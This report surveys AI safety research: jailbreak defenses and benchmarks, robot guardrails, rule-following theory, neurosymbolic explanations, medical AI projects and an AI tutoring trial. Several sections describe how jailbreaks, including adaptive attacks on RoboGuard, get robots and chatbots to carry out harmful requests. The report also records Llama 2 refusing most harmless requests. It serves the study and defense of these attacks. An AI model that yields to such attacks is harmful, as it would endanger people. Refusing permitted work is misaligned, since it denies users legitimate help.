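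Robey and colleagues also tried an attack adapted to SmoothLLM, but it did no better than the ordinary version. However, this test covered only one way of adapting an attack, and *Science of Safe AI* noted in 2025 that AI systems in general often fail against new attacks even when they perform well against known ones.

### JailbreakBench

Researchers could not easily compare such results because they used different harmful requests and different judges, and many kept their prompts private. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) provided a common test. The center helped fund this work through one of its Amazon fellowships, which supported Robey, a lead author.

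The test has 100 harmful behaviors in ten categories drawn from OpenAI's usage policies, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic. One harmful request asks for a business model for a fake charity, while its harmless partner asks for a description of businesses that have illegally used donations. A defense that blocks every mention of charity fraud would stop the harmful request but also block the harmless one. The harmless requests revealed this kind of overblocking in Llama 2. Two of the four attacks in the first round of tests never succeeded against it, but it also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, compared with 9% for Vicuna.

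To choose an automatic judge, the team had three experts label 200 answers to jailbreak prompts. The experts agreed about 95% of the time, and the team treated the majority label as correct. It then added 100 harmless examples and compared six automatic judges with the labels. A method that looks for set phrases matched only 56% of the labels, while GPT-4 matched 90.3% and Llama 3 70B, an open model, matched 90.7%. The team chose Llama 3 because a company can change or withdraw a closed model such as GPT-4, which would make old results impossible to reproduce.

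The chosen judge still labeled 11.6% of acceptable answers harmful and missed 5.5% of harmful ones. At those rates, an attack that worked on 10 of 100 requests would appear to work on about 20. The error is probably smaller in most tests. Many attacks scored exactly 0%, so the judge seems to classify plain refusals correctly and make most of its mistakes on borderline answers. Even so, a difference of a few percentage points between two defenses is weak evidence that one is better.

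The public record includes each attack's prompts, the model's answers and the judge's verdicts, so others can check whether an attack succeeded. Publishing working jailbreaks could help people misuse language models. Chao and colleagues argued that most of the attack code was already public, that search engines offer most of the same information, and that developers can use the prompts to train safer models. They showed the material to leading AI companies before releasing it.

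SmoothLLM did less well here than in its original tests. On Vicuna, it cut the success rate of an odd-character attack from 80% to 4%, but it cut the success rate of a popular hand-written prompt only from 90% to 73%. One would expect this difference if the defense depends on attacks being fragile. A third attack still succeeded 68% of the time on Vicuna and 56% on GPT-4, although the original paper had reported that SmoothLLM reduced its success rate to nearly zero. A competing defense, Erase-and-Check, never let more than 25% of attacks through. All these attacks came from tests on undefended models, so attacks adapted to the defenses could do better.

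The judge inside SmoothLLM may explain part of the gap. For these tests, the team used Llama Guard, which had missed 61% of harmful answers in the comparison of judges. If four of ten copies produced harmful answers, SmoothLLM with a perfect judge would always return one of the six acceptable ones. Llama Guard would also let through two or three of the harmful answers, so the user would receive a harmful answer almost 30% of the time.

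The newest model in the published tests is a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, so the results can't show whether the benchmark still distinguishes between current models. Low scores also become harder to interpret over time because the benchmark is open. Developers can train on the published prompts, and a model that resists them may still fail against new ones. The rules also exclude attacks that use images or change the developer's instructions.

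### RoboGuard

Whether a robot's action is harmful often depends on its surroundings. Parking in a doorway is usually a nuisance, but during a fire it could kill someone. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboGuard, a system designed to check whether a robot's plans are safe in the place where it is working.

The designer writes general rules, such as not harming anyone, and describes the actions the robot can take. As the robot moves, its software keeps a map of places, objects and people. A separate language model reads the rules and the map and writes specifications in temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "always", "never" and "eventually". If a person is standing in region 3, one specification might be "never go to region 3". RoboGuard turns the specifications into an automaton and follows the proposed plan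 through it, action by action. If the plan ends in a permitted state, the robot carries it out; otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes a safe plan.

The language model that writes the specifications never receives the user's request, so a jailbreak in the request can't reach it directly. Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the checking step always returns a plan that meets the specifications. The proof doesn't cover whether the specifications are right, and the failures came from errors in them. To write the right specifications in some tests, the model had to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

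The team tested seven kinds of harmful behavior, including blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded in simulation:

| Type of request | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed jailbreak template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, adapted with full access to RoboGuard's internal state | – | 5.2% |

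The robot still completed all the safe tasks. The last row is the most informative, because a determined attacker would adapt to the defense. With 210 tests per attack, 5.2% is about 11 dangerous plans, which is a large improvement but still too many for a robot that works among people. When the language model had to write the specifications without first working through the rules step by step, the success rate of attacks in the office-building tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

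On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. The requests were five rewordings each of seven behaviors, so they are weaker evidence than 35 unrelated requests would be. Even if the 35 tests were independent, RoboGuard's true failure rate could be as high as 8%.

RoboGuard can protect only the people on its map. In one test, an attacker told the robot to find a person and run into them. RoboGuard let the robot explore while the map was empty, then blocked the plan once the robot detected someone. If the sensors had missed the person, no specification would have protected them. The racing car's proofs had the same weakness when its laser rays bounced off shiny surfaces. Temporal logic over actions such as "go to region 3" also captures little about speed or braking distance, so a fast machine would need another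 kind of specification. The US defense research agency DARPA, the Army's research laboratory and the NSF were among the funders.

### Logicbreaks and steering by attention

RoboGuard keeps its rules separate from the user's text. Chatbot developers often put their rules in the same input as the user's request, where the two can conflict. In *Logicbreaks* (2024), Xue, Khare and colleagues, including Alur, Goel and Wong, developed a theory of when a language model follows such rules.

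The theory covers rules of the form "if P and Q, then R". In one example, from the video game Minecraft, a sheep gives wool, wool gives string, a log gives a stick, and string and a stick give a fishing rod. A player who starts with a sheep and a log can make wool and a stick first, then string, then the rod. At each step, a model that follows the rules must keep every fact it has established, apply every rule whose conditions hold, and add nothing that the rules don't support. Xue and colleagues proved that these three properties together are equivalent to correct reasoning, so every failure violates at least one of them. For instance, a chatbot that ignores its developer's rule about a forbidden topic has failed to apply a rule whose conditions hold.

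They also proved that a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, can follow such rules perfectly if the input isn't too long. A transformer gives each part of its input a share of "attention", which determines how much that part affects the next step. In their design, a single layer concentrates attention on the rules whose conditions hold, adds those rules' conclusions to the known facts, and rounds the result to a yes or no for each fact. But because the layer adds up contributions, other text in the prompt can outweigh a rule, and the team proved that this can break any of the three properties.

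Larger models showed a similar pattern. In one set of attacks on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the sixth layer's attention on the suppressed rule fell from 0.95 to 0.30. Attention on the suppressed rules also fell in most layers of Llama 3, though that test used only 15 prompts. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that lost attention causes the failures. The theory also leaves out rules learned in safety training, which cause many of a model's refusals. The funders included ARPA-H, Amazon and an OpenAI grant program for research on controlling very capable AI.

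If a model breaks rules because it gives them too little attention, increasing that attention should help. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method based on this idea, called InstABoost. It adds a constant B to the raw attention score of every word in an instruction, which multiplies that word's weight by e^B before the network rescales all the weights to add up to 1. If an instruction has 10% of the attention and e^B is 5, its share rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 36%.

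In the theory, the boost multiplies the force that competing text needs to override an instruction by roughly (m·e^B + k)/(m + k), where m is the number of instruction rules that apply and k is the number of competing ones. With two instruction rules, eight competing ones and a multiplier e^B of 5, the factor is 1.8. With 98 competing rules it is only 1.08, so the protection nearly disappears in a long conversation. A larger boost would help, but one that is too large outweighs the user's question.

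Guardieiro and colleagues tested the method on 15 tasks with a small version of Llama 3. The model's success rate at expressing a given emotion rose from 69% with the instruction alone to 88% with the boost. Results on factual questions and on avoiding toxic language barely changed. In the "jailbreak" tasks, they instructed the model to comply with harmful requests, and the boost raised compliance from 0% to 59%. The method therefore strengthens whatever instruction its operator chooses, including harmful ones. It requires access to the model's internal workings, so it is mainly a tool for developers and people who run open models.

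The evidence that the boost can work as a defense comes from a small network trained on logic problems. In that network, the boost made all three kinds of rule-breaking harder to cause, while accuracy on ordinary problems fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%. None of the 15 tasks on Llama 3 tested whether boosting a safety instruction would stop a jailbreak.

In *Provable vs Impossible Trust*, a talk at the center's seminar in September 2025, Wong presented the steering work and argued that defenders cannot monitor "stateless attackers", presumably people whose separate requests nobody can link. SmoothLLM would not help against them, because it examines each input on its own. Robey, who worked on SmoothLLM, JailbreakBench and RoboGuard, has since moved to Carnegie Mellon University.

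## Explanations that doctors and other users can act on

Suppose a model detects pneumonia in chest X-rays partly by relying on a label that one hospital, which treats the sickest patients, prints in the corner of its images. If a doctor asks for a reason, a language model attached to the system can write a convincing paragraph about cloudy patches in the lower lung. The diagnosis may be right and the paragraph medically sound, but the doctor can't use that paragraph to predict when the model will fail. A faithful explanation reflects what produced the answer, so here it would mention the label.

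A model's correct answers are weak evidence of how it reached them. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to imitate 19 automata, the kind of state diagram that Alur works with. In the simplest task, the input at each step is either "flip the switch" or "do nothing", and the network has to report whether the switch is on. A person would track the switch step by step, but a transformer can count all the flips at once and check whether the total is odd. The best networks scored above 99% on new 100-step sequences similar to those in training. On the switch task, accuracy fell when sequences were longer or had an unusual number of flips, probably because the network had never learned which of the rarer totals are odd. A user who assumed it worked step by step would not expect the number of flips to matter. Transformers trained to output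 the state after each step, with a bias toward recent steps, kept perfect accuracy. Goel, a member of the center, did this work at Microsoft Research.

### Scallop

People can be surer of how a system reasons if they write the reasoning themselves. Scallop is a language for doing this in neurosymbolic programs, which combine logical rules with neural networks. Naik's group first proposed it in 2021, before the center opened. Li, Huang and Naik (2023) describe the full language in *Scallop*. DARPA, the NSF and the US Navy's research office paid for the work.

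A standard exercise shows how it works. The program receives images of two handwritten digits and has to give their sum. During training it is told the correct sum but never which digits the images show. A neural network assigns probabilities to the possible digits in each image, and a rule says that if the first digit is a and the second is b, the sum is a + b. Suppose the correct sum is 3 and the partly trained network gives these probabilities:

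| Digit | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Two pairs of digits add up to 3. The pair 1 and 2 has a probability of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the pair 2 and 1 has 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The program therefore gives the correct sum a probability of 0.34, and training should raise it.

Because the calculation consists of multiplying and adding, Scallop can compute how much each of the network's probabilities affects the result. Raising the second image's probability of being a 2 by 0.01 would raise the probability of the correct sum by 0.007, since the first image is probably a 1. The same increase for a 1 in the second image would add only 0.002, and for a 7 it would add nothing. The training algorithm uses these numbers to adjust the network, so its prediction for the second image moves toward 2.

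One example doesn't show which image is the 1 and which is the 2. But some training examples contain the same digit twice, so each image in those examples must show half the sum. Over thousands of examples, the only way to get every sum right is to read the digits correctly.

Each way of reaching a conclusion from the rules is a proof, and the number of proofs increases quickly. A sum of two digits has at most ten, while a sum of four digits can have 670. In other tasks, proofs may share facts, so adding their probabilities would count some possibilities twice. The exact calculation can then take exponentially longer as the number of proofs grows. Scallop saves time by keeping only the k most probable proofs. With k set to 1, it would keep only the first pair in the example and estimate the probability as 0.28 instead of 0.34.

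With k set to 3, one pass through the training data took 72 seconds for sums of two digits and 77 seconds for sums of four. With k set to 10, those times rose to about 3 minutes and 72 minutes. DeepProbLog, another group's earlier system, counts every proof and took about six hours for sums of two digits. For sums of four, it processed only 4,000 of the 15,000 examples in 40 days.

Writing known rules into a program can greatly reduce the training it needs. Li and colleagues tested Scallop on a maze game in which a player must reach a flag without touching an enemy. After 50 practice games, the Scallop program won 99.4% of its test games. A purely neural program won 84.9% after 50,000 practice games. Scallop had an advantage in this comparison because its programmers supplied the rules of the game, while the neural program had to learn them.

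A Scallop proof faithfully explains how the program got from the recognized symbols to the answer, but not why the network recognized those symbols. When Li and colleagues checked the intermediate facts by hand, most errors came from the networks. In a task about family relationships, for example, the language network extracted only 85% of the stated relationships correctly. A person reading the proof could find the wrong fact and correct it, but would still not know why the network had misread the sentence.

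Two newer systems from Penn reduce the computing time. *Lobster* (Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues, 2025) runs the logical part on graphics processors, the chips that already run the neural part. It runs Scallop-style programs 5.3 times faster on average, though on one image task the training time fell only from 41 hours to 32. The faster hardware processes proofs more quickly but doesn't stop their number from growing.

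In *CTSketch*, Choi, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2025) changed the calculation by splitting it into layers. To add 1,024 digits, their program adds pairs of digits, then pairs of those sums, and so on through ten layers. Each layer needs only a table of its possible inputs and outputs. In the last layer, each half of the digits can add up to anything from 0 to 4,608, so the table has about 21 million entries. But the table is so regular that the program can store a close approximation of it in about 18,000 numbers.

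On sums of 16 digits, CTSketch got the exact total right 84% of the time and Scallop 8%. Scallop timed out at 64 digits. At 1,024 digits, CTSketch's network still read 93.7% of the individual digits correctly, but CTSketch got the exact total right only 2.7% of the time. CTSketch needs the approximate tables only in training. In use, it runs the original program on the most probable digits, so the program's steps remain exact. The main limitation is that someone has to split the program into small parts by hand, which is easy for addition but may be impossible for a complicated medical guideline.

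Researchers elsewhere are still working on the same trade-off. *DPNL* (2026) presents a method that counts every proof and can learn from sums of two four-digit numbers, but it runs out of time with eight-digit numbers. Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026), in *CASPER*, point out that approximate methods, including Scallop and CTSketch, can't guarantee that a network's outputs, taken together, satisfy a set of rules. Their layer adjusts the outputs until they do. On large game maps it always produced a valid path, while the approximate methods they tested did so less than 7% of the time. Such a guarantee matters in medicine if, for instance, a system must never recommend two drugs that are dangerous together.

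### Named features, programs and short series of questions

People can name the features that identify a sparrow, even though they can't write rules for recognizing one from its pixels. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for each feature on a list, then predicts what the image shows using only those scores. Experts usually have to write the list. In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) had the language model GPT-3 write it instead, with entries such as "brown head with white stripes". Their system, LaBo, selects features that distinguish one class from the others and don't repeat each other. CLIP, a model that compares images with text, then scores how well each feature fits the image.

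Across 11 sets of images, LaBo averaged 63.4% accuracy with one training image per class, against 51.7% for a comparable model without named features. With all the training data, it was slightly worse, at 85.7% against 87.4%. LaBo's explanations in words accurately show how the feature scores produced a prediction, but CLIP may give "brown head" a high score because of something in the picture other than a brown head.

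Language models can also explain themselves by writing out their reasoning before an answer, but the answer need not follow from what they wrote. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, including Callison-Burch and Wong, 2023) has the model translate the question into a program, which an ordinary solver then runs to produce the answer. If a ward has 12 free beds, admits 5 patients and discharges 2 of them, the model might write "free = 12 − 5 + 2", and the solver returns 9. This method beat ordinary written reasoning on 9 of 10 benchmarks, with the largest gain, 21.4%, on questions about family relationships.

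*Logic-LM* (2023), from another group, describes a similar design, and its guarantee holds only if the translation is correct. If the model misreads "discharges" as "admits", the solver will compute the wrong number. A user can catch that mistake by reading the short program, but the program doesn't show why the model misread the word.

Many explanations of existing models highlight the parts of the input that supposedly mattered, such as certain patches of an image. If a model answers "pneumonia" when given only the highlighted patches but changes its answer when one more patch is added, the explanation was poor. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, showed how to guarantee that the answer stays the same when a limited number of parts are added. Their method runs the model many times on copies of the input with parts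 randomly removed, then averages the answers.

Suppose each feature has a 0.1 probability of surviving the thinning. A newly added feature is absent from 90% of the runs, so it can't change any class's average by more than 0.1. At worst, it lowers the leading class by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, which narrows the gap by 0.2. If the leading class is ahead by 0.7, adding any three features can't change the prediction. But the model receives only a tenth of the features in each run, which can make it less accurate. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025), from the same group, requires only that the prediction stay the same for most additions, so it needs much less thinning. Both guarantees show that the highlighted features are enough to determine the prediction, but not that a doctor would consider them relevant.

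When information is missing, a short series of questions may be more useful than an explanation afterwards. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (2025), by a team that includes Vidal and Hassani, gives a way to choose the questions. The method asks the question that it expects to reduce uncertainty the most. Because a language model's own probabilities are often a poor measure of its uncertainty, the method uses the size of the sets that conformal prediction produces. Suppose eight diagnoses are possible and equally likely. If the method asked about fever, either answer would leave four, while asking about a rash would leave either seven or one. The method compares the average logarithm of the number left. In base 2, this is 2 for fever and about 2.5 for the rash, so it asks about fever. The team tested the method on the game Twenty Questions and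 on simulated medical interviews, where its accuracy was competitive with that of other methods.

### Medical projects

The center's seed grants pair engineers with doctors at Penn's medical school. The center announced that a committee had chosen seven projects from 18 applications for the first round, "to be funded annually at $100,000". In one, Naik and the oncologist Ravi Parikh planned a neurosymbolic model to predict which cancer patients would die within 180 days. The model would work through a patient's record step by step, as a clinician would. Another team, including Osbert Bastani, planned to detect glaucoma in photographs of the eye, starting with people of African ancestry because the disease affects them disproportionately and researchers have studied them too little. Other teams worked on breast cancer risk and on what to display during newborn resuscitation.

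*Six Interdisciplinary Projects Receive Support from ASSET Center Seed Grants* (Melissa Pappas, 2024) describes the second round of grants. One project, led by Mark Yatskar and the radiologist James Gee, applies concept bottlenecks to X-rays, using features from medical literature instead of GPT-3's general knowledge. Their group published a first version, *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), the month before Penn announced the grant. It was designed for cases like the label in the corner of the X-ray, where a model relies on a clue that stops working elsewhere. On test sets built around such misleading clues, it outperformed standard models by 32.4% on average, so the method already had good evidence behind it when the grant was announced.

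In another project from the second round, Wong and the surgeon Daniel Hashimoto set out to build an assistant for gallbladder removal. Cutting in the wrong place during this operation can injure the bile duct. According to Pappas, expert surgeons hesitate to trust AI warnings that come without reasons, so they ignore them. The planned assistant would explain, in terms that surgeons use, why an area is safe or unsafe.

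Wong, Hashimoto and colleagues published *The FIX Benchmark* in September 2024. It tests whether the features in an explanation match those that experts use, in fields from surgery to cosmology. For gallbladder operations, these features are anatomical structures such as the liver and gallbladder. The team found that popular explanation methods matched expert knowledge poorly, which supports the project's premise that surgeons need a different kind of explanation. A 2025 successor, *T-FIX*, applies the same idea to explanations that language models write. Neither benchmark tests whether an assistant prevents injuries or changes surgeons' decisions. In a 2025 seminar talk, Wong treated agreement with experts and mathematical guarantees as two parts of the same work.

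ARPA-H funds the largest medical project. The ASSET Center's *AI Meets Medicine* describes a four-year, $7 million award, led by Alur, for systems that predict how patients with breast cancer, heart attacks or sepsis will respond to treatment. The award record, HigherGov's *D24AC00253*, lists $6,850,181 and an end date of August 2028. It also lists somewhat different uses: preventing cardiac arrest in hospital, starting palliative care early alongside cancer treatment, and recognizing and treating sepsis in time. These uses mostly involve identifying who needs attention soon, which may be easier to do from hospital records than predicting which treatment will work best for a particular patient.

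The team has registered an observational study, NCT06694181. It covers adults admitted to Penn's hospitals since 2017 with a heart condition, a risk of sepsis or invasive breast cancer, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *Safe and Explainable AI*. FindATrial's *Safe and explainable AI to help doctors with heart disease* lists an estimated enrollment of 300,000. The study started in November 2025, and WhichTrial's *Safe and Explainable AI* gives November 2028 as the expected completion date.

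With so many patients, the team could accurately measure how often the models are right, including for fairly rare outcomes. But an observational study doesn't assign some patients to care with the models and others to care without them, so even if the predictions were excellent, it wouldn't establish whether doctors who see them make better decisions. The award's publications so far include methods such as CTSketch, which the team tested on digits and puzzles, and the theory of rule-following in *Logicbreaks*. This work may lead to useful clinical models, but there is no evidence yet that they help patients.

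A smaller Penn study, listed on MedPath, surveys 50 oncologists who treat lung cancer. They compare explanations from a neurosymbolic model with those from standard methods that analyze a finished model from outside. The main outcome is how trustworthy the doctors find the explanations. Higher ratings for the neurosymbolic explanations would show that doctors prefer them, but doctors can also trust a false explanation. A better test would include cases in which the model is wrong and count how often the explanation helps the doctor notice the error.

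Some evidence from outside Penn suggests that doctors can benefit from predictions with explanations. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, published in 2026, 20 physicians each assessed ten real lung cancer cases, first alone and then with a model's prediction and a chart of the factors behind it. Their accuracy in predicting whether treatment would control the disease rose from 57% to 65%. They correctly identified 87% of the patients whose disease it would control, up from 72%, but they also wrongly predicted control slightly more often. Since the physicians saw the prediction and explanation together, the prediction alone may have produced the whole improvement. They also saw each case twice, which gave them more time to think.

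### A randomized trial of AI tutoring

The clearest test of how AI help affects people took place at a high school in Turkey. Osbert Bastani, Hamsa Bastani of Penn's business school, and others reported the results in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), which a scientific journal published the following year.

Nearly a thousand students in three grades took part in the fall of 2023. The team randomly assigned whole classes to one of three groups for four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, the first group had only books and notes. The second could also use GPT Base, a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints instead of answers. Its instructions also included the correct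 solution to each problem and teachers' advice on common mistakes.

| Group | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score, compared with books and notes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The students with GPT Base did better while they could use it and worse once they couldn't. Many had simply asked it for the answer. The students didn't realize they had learned less, so their impressions would have been a poor way to evaluate the tool. The survey of oncologists could have the same problem, because people may feel well informed by an explanation that has taught them little.

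GPT Tutor prevented the harm, but its users learned no more than students with books and notes, despite more than doubling their practice scores. GPT Tutor was given the solutions, whereas GPT Base answered correctly only about half the time. The trial therefore can't show whether GPT Tutor's advantage came from its hints, from fewer mistakes, or from both.

Later trials suggest that results depend heavily on how students use AI. In a 2025 study by André Barcaui, 120 Brazilian undergraduates studied a topic either with unrestricted use of ChatGPT or by traditional means. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group scored 57.5% and the others 68.5%. Carefully designed AI tutors have done better. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) gave Harvard physics students a tutor that led them through prepared solutions one step at a time, and the students learned about twice as much as in a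 well-taught class, in less time. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, also published in 2025, six weeks of after-school sessions with GPT-4 and a teacher raised test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. That is a large effect for such a short program, but the comparison group had no extra sessions, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time with a teacher.
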